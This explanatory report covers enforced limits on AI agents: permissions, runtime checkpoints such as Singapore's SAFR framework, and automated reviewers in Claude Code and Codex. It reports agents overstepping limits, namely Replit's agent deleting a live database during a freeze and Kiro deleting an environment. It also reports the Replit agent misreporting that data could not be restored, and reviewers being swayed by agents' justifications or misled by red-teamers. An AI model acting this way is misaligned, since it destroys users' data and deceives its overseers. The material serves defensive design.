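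An enforced limit works outside the model. It can be set through permissions, which might let an account read a database but not delete it, or through credentials, the passwords and keys that show which account is making a request. An agent without the key to a system cannot use that system. A company can also put a program between the agent and everything the agent acts on. This program checks each proposed action and passes on only those its rules allow, much like Anderson's reference monitor.

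A limit written into an agent's instructions cannot be a hard block, because only the agent itself applies it. Even a capable agent may occasionally break such a limit. During a long task, it may give more weight to a recent error message than to a rule it read hours earlier, or it may decide that the rule's author would have allowed an exception.

Instructions can also be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, although they were connected to real systems.

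Outsiders may add their own instructions. In 2025 someone planted a malicious instruction in a code-editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, traced this to an access token whose scope was too wide. That scope was an enforced limit, but somebody had set it too loosely, so enforced limits can fail too.

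### One deletion, two designs

Suppose an AI agent maintains the example company's supplier database. The company has a live copy, which the payment system uses, and a test copy. The company has declared a code freeze until Monday, so nobody may change the live system while the accounts department closes the month's books. On Saturday the agent runs into an error and decides to delete and rebuild the database. That would be a reasonable repair on the test copy, but the agent has mistaken the live copy for the test copy.

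| | Limit in the instructions only | Limit in permissions as well |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | An engineer's login, and a text forbidding changes during the freeze | Its own account, which can read the live copy but change only the test copy, and the same text |
| What the agent does | Sends a command to delete the live copy | Sends a command to delete the live copy |
| What the database checks | Whether the engineer's login may delete it, which it may | Whether the agent's account may delete it, which it may not |
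| Result | The live copy is gone | The live copy is intact, and the agent receives an error message |
| What the log shows | The engineer deleted the database | The agent tried to delete the database |

In the left-hand column, the database worked as designed. It accepted deletions from the engineer's login because engineers sometimes need to delete things. It had no record of the freeze, which existed only in the agent's instructions.

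In the right-hand column, the agent can still request the deletion, but a checking program first looks up whether the request concerns the live copy, whether a freeze is in force and whether a recent backup exists. The program has to get these facts from the database and the company's calendar, because the agent is wrong about which copy it is working on and would repeat the mistake in its request. The program refuses the request because it concerns the live copy during a freeze.

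After Monday, the program would pass the same request to an engineer. If the engineer agreed, a separate program would make a backup and carry out that one deletion, using a key that the agent never holds. The company would keep its backups under another account that neither the agent nor the deletion program could reach, in case one of the permissions was wrong.

The agent makes the same mistake in both columns. With an enforced limit, a less reliable agent causes more refusals, but the suppliers' records survive.

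### How reliable would an instruction have to be?

Let p be the chance that an agent breaks an instruction on an occasion when doing so would seem to help with its task, and n the number of such occasions. If the occasions are independent, the chance that the agent breaks the instruction at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent complies 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A large company with many agents could reach 1,000 occasions quickly.

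An enforced limit fails if someone has set it up wrongly. Let c be the chance of that. If the company uses both kinds of limit, it suffers harm only when the setting is wrong and the agent also breaks the instruction:

c × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With c at 2%, the chance of harm falls from 63% to 1.3%. If the agent were ten times less reliable, it would almost certainly break the instruction at some point, but the chance of harm would still be only 2%. As long as the agent cannot change the setting, the enforced limit keeps the risk at or below c, however badly the agent performs. These values of p and c are illustrative.

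Better models are a reason to rely more on instructions. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaching an instruction on each relevant occasion would have only a 1% chance of a breach over 1,000 occasions, even without an enforced limit. But a company would struggle to show that its agent is that reliable. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, it would have to observe about 3,000 relevant occasions without a breach, and for 1 in 100,000 it would need about 300,000. The test occasions would also have to resemble the real ones. By contrast, an engineer can test a permission in a minute by using the agent's account to try to delete a dummy database with the same settings as the live one.

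### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent several days building an application with the agent and posted about it on X.

On the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its actions the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong.

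The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. An agent's report on the damage it has done therefore needs checking too, preferably by someone who can see the backups.

Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a code freeze. A user could tell the agent to freeze the code, but the agent could still access and change the live data.

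Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, called it unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He said Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones. An agent working on a new feature could then delete only development data. Masad also pointed users to the one-click restore and said Replit was working on a planning and discussion mode in which the agent could not change the code. Users could then enforce a freeze through a setting instead of relying on the agent to follow a request.

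Separating the databases is the stronger protection, because it applies even if the user never thinks to declare a freeze. It does not protect the live data when a user deliberately asks the agent to work on it, so restorable backups still matter.

### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In the AWS case, the company already had a permission system and a practice of second approvals. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an outage the previous December had involved Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent. Amazon disputes much of the report and has published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's replies.

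| | Financial Times, citing AWS employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, in a "brief" interruption |
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role, which was user error and not a fault of the AI |
| Permissions | AWS gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers using them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
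| Second approval | Normally required, but the engineers did not need one | Required for production access since the incident |
| Another outage | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS, so its failure did not interrupt their websites or data. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

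The accounts conflict most sharply over the second outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong inside the company without reaching customers, but the public evidence does not show whether that happened.

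Both accounts of the cause describe a role with more permissions than it should have had, so they differ less than their wording suggests. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer typing by hand, could have caused the same problem. This is correct, and it is a good argument for enforced limits, because if a role allows someone to delete a live environment, every person and program that uses it could cause an outage.

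It is a weaker defence of the decision to let an agent use that role. An engineer may need wide permissions for rare repairs and go months without using most of them. An agent with a narrow task doesn't need them, and it can carry out far more actions in a day. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. But an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate per action as an engineer will make more in total if it acts more often.

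Amazon also stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But users can configure which actions it may take, so the protection depends on their settings. Approval prompts also have problems, which the next section covers.

After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access (access to the systems that customers use) and gave staff more training. Amazon mentions "numerous" other safeguards without listing them. Its statements do not specify whether a colleague must approve each change or only the engineer's access. Approving each change would prevent an agent from deleting a live environment with only one engineer's approval, but if the colleague approves only the access, an agent using it later could still make the same mistake.

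Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review. Practice is often looser. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. A company that relies on human review should therefore make the system wait until the review is done.

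Replit's freeze was an instruction that nothing enforced, while AWS enforced a limit that was set incorrectly. Replit's users could not have fixed their problem by testing permissions, because the product had no permissions that separated the agent from live data. AWS could have found its fault in advance by listing what the role allowed.

### Limits that permissions cannot express

Permissions are a crude way to limit an agent. Deloitte notes that access controls protect the entry points to a system but contain no information about the agent's purpose or the wider task. Suppose the example company's agent may change supplier records but may not delete the database. It could replace every supplier's bank details with a blank without exceeding its permissions, and this would do about as much damage as deleting the database.

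A checking program can close part of this gap because it can count and compare. It might hold any change that affects more than 20 suppliers in an hour, or any new bank account that does not match a letter on file. Someone has to think of each rule in advance, so the program works best against kinds of damage the company can describe.

Some limits, such as "choose the simplest repair" and "do not pressure suppliers", require judgement and can't be written as fixed rules, so a company has little choice but to put them in the agent's instructions. It should first work out the worst the agent could do if it ignored them. For example, if an agent that cannot pay or delete anything sends a rude email, the company can apologise.

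Instructions are also useful alongside an enforced limit. An agent told about the freeze can plan its weekend's work around it, while one that hasn't been told may send repeated requests and waste the engineers' time. TechTarget quotes Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall calling AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries", which fairly describes instructions but not a database that rejects a command.

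The main objection to tight permissions is that they slow everyone down. Engineers have to work out what each agent needs, and an agent that lacks one permission may stop overnight with the job half done. James Andersen of Moor Insights & Strategy told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver give AI "a bit too much latitude". A company can reduce these delays by starting each agent with permission to read and to work on a test copy. It can then add permissions when the log shows that a task needs them, and set each one to expire so that it does not outlast the task.

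### Singapore's checkpoints for financial agents

Financial authorities have begun to describe enforced limits in some detail. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). At that speed, detective controls come too late to stop many bad payments.

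On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR). Eight companies helped to develop it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The paper proposes a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the execution of that decision.

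Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the checkpoint. If the example company's agent wanted to pay the €80,000 invoice, they would work as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured record, which SAFR calls a governance envelope. It contains the proposed payment, the reason for it and the supporting evidence.
2. An identity check compares the agent with its entry in a register. If the agent does not match a registered one, the process ends here.
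3. A store of controls supplies the rules that apply to the payment. They can come from company policy, regulation, the terms of the product and the user's own mandate.
4. A "disposition engine" tests the payment against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. A log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace records the decision.

The four outcomes are to execute the action automatically, let it proceed but flag it for review ("observe"), escalate it, or deny it. The company might execute a €3,000 payment to a regular supplier at once and observe payments to suppliers it has used only once or twice. It would escalate the €80,000 invoice to the finance manager and deny any payment to a firm under sanctions. Because the review comes after the action, "observe" suits only actions that can be reversed.

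The design is sound, but a bank would have to get two points right. The envelope comes from the agent, so the engine should check it against records that the agent cannot edit. The engine also evaluates only "in-scope" actions, so the checkpoint has no effect on actions that the bank leaves out of scope or that the agent sends to the payment system by another route.

According to Rajah & Tann Asia, firms have already applied the framework to payments and treasury work, document reviews in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. Rajah & Tann Asia's summary does not include how many bad actions the checkpoints stopped or how many good ones they delayed.

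SAFR is also not a rule, so a bank in Singapore could ignore it without breaching anything. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, explains that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. PYMNTS, by contrast, writes that MAS "is asking banks to check" agents before they act.

### Why an agent should not have the customer's password

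A checkpoint is easy to avoid if the agent can log in as its user. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that the head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November 2026 against giving agents those details. Chia pointed out that a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or follows the customer's instructions, and that it is unclear who is responsible if it does not.

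Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay bills of up to €200 and gives it the password to an account holding €15,000. The bank has no record of the €200 limit and treats the agent's login as the customer's, so the agent can spend whatever the bank lets the customer spend, which is the whole balance. Kiro likewise had more access than its task required when it used an engineer's permissions.

MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol. According to Goh, a bank would use it to learn the agent's identity, whom it represents, and its authority, mandate, origin and reliability. The bank could then set terms for that agent and give it a separate, secure channel. The bank itself would enforce the €200 limit. Much depends on who vouches for the information, because if an agent could write its own mandate, the limit would again depend on the agent following its instructions.

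MAS will also test agents in a sandbox, a controlled trial, with the Future of Finance Institute. In one of the two planned uses, an agent would watch a company's cash and upcoming payments and decide when to move money between accounts. The company would set the agent's mandate, while the bank would set its own controls and the terms on which it accepts each instruction. The lower of the two limits would apply, so an error in the company's mandate would do less damage.

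### Binding expectations come later

MAS issued separate guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Unlike SAFR, they set out what the regulator expects of financial institutions. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they take effect on 7 October 2027 and apply to every institution and every form of AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability. Institutions are also expected to manage risks throughout an AI system's life and to cover AI they buy from others, all in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026).

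Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks digital regulation, lists October 2027 as the date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and the institution's capability to manage AI. An institution could therefore have a committee in charge of its agents' risks a year before MAS expects the life cycle controls to be in place. MAS also intends to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help, so detailed expectations about checkpoints may come even later.

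American banking regulators' main guidance on model risk does not cover AI agents. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in place since 2011, with SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software that does not rely on statistical, economic or financial theories. This has an odd result for a bank that uses an agent to make payments:

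| System | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Statistical model that scores loan applicants | Yes |
| AI agent that prepares and sends payments | No |
| Fixed limit that blocks the agent's payments above $50,000 | No |

Neither the agent nor the limit that restrains it falls under the guidance, but the same footnote says that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for systems outside the guidance. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, but supervisors may still act against a bank whose poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

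The idea of "effective challenge" in SR 26-2 would suit agents well. It means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Applied to an agent, it would give decisions about the agent's permissions to people who do not depend on its output. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement by the regulator of US national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

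### What the agent must not be able to change

Neither SAFR nor SR 26-2 is binding, so a company has to decide for itself which parts of its system to put out of an agent's reach. To decide, it can ask which single change by the agent would have let the database deletion command through or hidden it.

| Out of the agent's reach | What could happen if the agent could change it |
|---|---|
| Its permissions | The database accepts the deletion |
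| Its limits | The checking program finds no freeze in force |
| Its reviewer | The request goes to someone who will approve it, or the agent approves it itself |
| Its log | Staff find the database missing and cannot tell why |

An agent's permissions include its credentials, any passwords saved on the computer where it runs, and any ability to grant access. If an agent cannot expand its own account's rights but can create a second account with more rights, it effectively controls its own permissions.

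Limits include the settings, the program that applies them, and the facts the program looks up. In the example, the agent must not be able to edit the calendar that records the freeze. Under the one-way rule, the agent may tighten a limit, but only a person may loosen it. Coding agents are the hard case because changing software is their job. A company can let one work on the payment system's screens and reports, and keep the checking program in a separate repository that the agent's account can read but not change.

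The agent should not be able to choose its reviewer, hold the reviewer's login or decide what the reviewer sees. If the agent is about to delete the live database but the reviewer's screen shows only the agent's summary, "rebuild test database", even an attentive engineer will approve it. The screen should show the database's name and record count, read directly from the database. The same applies if the reviewer is another AI model.

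The log has to record refused attempts as well as completed actions. An agent that tries to delete the live database three weeks in a row has a fault that somebody should fix, even if its permissions blocked every attempt. The entries should carry the agent's own name, because if it uses an engineer's login, its actions will be recorded as the engineer's.

Backups need the same protection, although they do not prevent the deletion. Lemkin lost little in the end because the restore function worked.

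A company can test all of these limits before it deploys an agent. On a copy of the system, an engineer logs in with the agent's account and tries to grant the account a new permission, raise a limit, approve a request and delete a log entry. All four attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat the test whenever someone changes a role or installs new software, because these changes can give an account what Amazon calls "broader permissions than expected".

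## Can an automated reviewer replace the person who approves an AI agent's actions?

Permissions cannot settle every case, because the same command can make a routine repair in one folder and do disastrous damage in another. For the remaining cases, makers of coding agents have mostly relied on approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user then acts as the second reviewer, sometimes hundreds of times a day. In 2026 both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI began to offer a separate AI model to review these actions instead.

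### How approval prompts wear out

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. People clearly can refuse, although they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous.

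Better evidence comes from users who have stopped the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of those rules cover any script in a language such as Python, so they approve almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python".

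*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. A company should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as a sign that its staff trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that the run may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

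Clearer prompts may help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The participants worked under three designs:

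| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model allows some actions and passes the rest to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| Person writes standing rules first | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

In the second design, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Standing rules did not help either, mostly because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved what they were asked about.

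### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. Anthropic launched it as a research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. It has since become the standard starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which the software decides, which is roughly this:

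1. Fixed rules come first. The user or the organisation can allow an action, refuse it or insist on a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. The agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without review, apart from exceptions such as settings files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

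The reviewer works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the case at length, but only if the first flags the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, reports that the second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real actions by agents the company's staff were using. The second pass also let more bad actions through, raising the miss rate on a set of 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%.

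Some actions are hard denials, which the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for them. The built-in example is sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this can do so only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Users cannot change these thresholds. Repeated blocks can mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not, or that the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems and is blocking ordinary work. A person can usually tell which is happening. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its task.

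### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's explanations

Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic wants the reviewer to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said".

If an agent mistook the live supplier database for the test copy, it would describe its deletion command as a rebuild of the test copy. A reviewer that read this description would be no more independent than a nurse who was told what to expect before checking. A reviewer given only the command and the engineer's original request might notice that they do not match.

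Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer more or less information. When the reviewer could also read the agent's messages and the results of its commands, it did worse on the overreaching actions. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but also blocked things the user had clearly asked for. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that agents' justifications make machine reviewers more likely to approve actions that break policy. Showing the reviewer the action's actual effect largely removed the problem, even when the reviewer could still see the agent's text.

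AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives almost the opposite advice for human reviewers. It recommends showing them the agent's chain of reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, because review becomes a formality when they see only the command. Reviewers do need more than the command, but the system itself can supply the data and the consequences, and the agent's reasoning is the part most likely to pass the agent's mistake on to the reviewer.

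A reviewer that cannot see the results of earlier commands may miss forbidden actions. If the agent proposes to cancel job 4417, for example, the reviewer may be unable to tell whose job that is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same recorded actions. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the earlier results and 4% with them. Anthropic still hides these results from the reviewer because hostile text could reach it through them. Claude Code partly makes up for this by looking up some facts itself. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and gives the reviewer the answer.

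### How OpenAI's Codex does it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox where it can edit files and run commands but by default cannot reach the network. It needs approval only to act outside the sandbox. Auto-review sends its approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

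| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions that fixed rules do not settle | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and the agent's actions | These, plus results of commands and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning |
| What repeated blocks cause | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
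| How a user can lift a block | By naming the exact action, unless it is a hard denial | By approving one retry of that action, which the reviewer may still refuse |

In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, agents took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agents found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. If each prompt takes 30 seconds, users would spend six hours answering all 720. With only three to answer, they could spend ten minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

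The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. An approval rate, like an override rate, cannot show how good a reviewer is, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached. The researchers caution that red-team testers, who deliberately look for weaknesses, have misled it into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

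### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic directly compared people with auto mode's reviewer. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. The reviewer then judged the same commands.

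The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
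| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There were 110 commands that neither the person nor the machine caught. If either one could block a command, the pair would have stopped the other 943, or 89.6% of the total. That is 76 percentage points more than the person alone and 0.6 points more than the machine alone.

People might add so little because they miss the same commands as the machine. If the misses had been independent, the number that both missed would have been:

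1,053 × (910/1,053) × (116/1,053) ≈ 100

If the testers' misses were independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands the reviewer missed. They caught six, leaving 110 that both missed, so there is some overlap. But even with independent misses, the pair would have stopped only 90.5% of dangerous commands. Adding a person helps little mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands of any kind.

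Fatigue explains part of that. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. But testers let about 83% through even before they had time to tire, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure.

### How far the result carries

The company tested its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Someone who could lose a year's work may read more carefully than someone paid to finish a task. Participants in Yan's study, who read plain descriptions instead of commands, blocked more than half of the overreaching actions, which suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can do. The figures are not directly comparable, because the actions were different and the task in Yan's study was easier to understand.

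The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% wrongly blocked suggests that auto mode is far from doing this, but that figure is based on the work of Anthropic's own staff, which the reviewer may suit unusually well.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who use manual approval may do riskier work.

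Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested agents against attacks by outsiders, who put hostile instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is better evidence of the value of checks. With one OpenAI model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it had both its sandbox and Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which may have changed the second figure.

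Real mistakes by an agent are harder to recognise than planted ones. The 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier test came from real sessions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not authorise every deletion that might tidy it.

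Yang and colleagues, who have no stated tie to the vendors, found much higher miss rates in November 2026. They ran three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and checked whether each product's own reviewer caught out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 such actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Qwen Code, a Chinese product, missed 28 of 35.

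The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, which helps explain why these figures differ so much from a catch rate of 89%. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known these rules, and the study did not test whether people would have guessed them.

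When the researchers added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Using a stronger reviewing model from the same company did not reliably help. Codex's misses rose from 77 of 84 to 82. Claude Code's fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the software treats a refusal as a block.

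The example company could therefore gain more from writing "delete only suppliers whose accounts have been closed for two years" than from buying a better reviewer. That instruction will not always be enough. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because it assessed the impact as limited. A rule about who may do what has to take priority over the reviewer's estimate of the likely harm.

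### A better second reviewer, or a machine approving a machine?

The case for an automated reviewer is that it has the qualities organisations have long wanted in a second reviewer. It decides without hearing the agent's argument, does not tire, and has no deadline. Trębacz and colleagues stress the separation of roles. An agent under pressure to finish its task may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Many users switch off approval prompts, so the alternative is often no reviewer.

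The case against replacing the human approver is that an automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated, so better models may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that shared errors are hard to detect because agreement between two models triggers no alarm and looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

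In current products, the agent and its reviewer risk sharing blind spots. Claude Code's reviewer is by default another Claude model, Codex's is another Codex agent, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues Qwen Code used one model for both jobs. The test with 1,053 people could not detect shared blind spots, because the researchers planted the commands rather than letting an agent choose them. The reviewer missed a larger share of the 52 real actions, which an agent had chosen. Shared blind spots could explain this, but these actions were also less obviously dangerous. A company could find out more by sending the same recorded actions to a reviewer from another developer and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses it catches.

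AWS argues that a language model should not have the final say on how risky an action is if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could influence it. AWS says fixed rules should decide and a model's opinion should be optional. Claude Code partly addresses the concern about influence by hiding command results from its reviewer, while Codex's reviewer can read them. However, fixed rules cannot determine whether "clean up" was meant to include a particular file. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply rules first and use a model for what remains, so they disagree with AWS mainly about how much to leave to the model.

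### Who may change the reviewer's rules

In Claude Code's auto mode, when an agent tries to edit protected settings files, the reviewer decides whether to allow it. The reviewer's default rules include blocking changes to the agent's own permissions, but a fixed refusal would be safer than relying on the reviewer's judgement. Claude Code also has a restricted type of session in which the reviewer cannot approve such edits, which is closer to the one-way rule.

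People can change an automated reviewer's rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, organisations write these rules in ordinary sentences and sort them into hard and soft blocks. A developer can add a personal exception that overrides the organisation's soft block, and Anthropic concedes that this is "not a hard policy boundary". Someone with access to the right settings can also replace the built-in list of hard denials. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings that administrators manage. Developers cannot override this rule, and it applies before an action reaches the reviewer. The reviewer also ignores rules stored in the project's own folder, because otherwise anyone who contributed a file could loosen the reviewer's rules. In Codex, an organisation's managed policy similarly takes precedence over a user's local one.

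The record of an approval therefore needs the version of the reviewing model as well as the version of its rules.

### What to leave to a person

Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This seems to conflict with a test in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people review under different conditions, with few requests, enough time and a clear view of what each action would do.

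In the example company, permissions would prevent the agent from deleting the live database. The automated reviewer would handle the few hundred commands a day that might do limited damage. An engineer would decide on the two or three that could do serious harm, such as replacing many suppliers' bank details, and would see the old and new values on screen when deciding.

As with the fake invoices, the company can occasionally plant a harmful request that cannot run. If the engineer approves it, the prompts for high-stakes changes are no longer getting careful review either.
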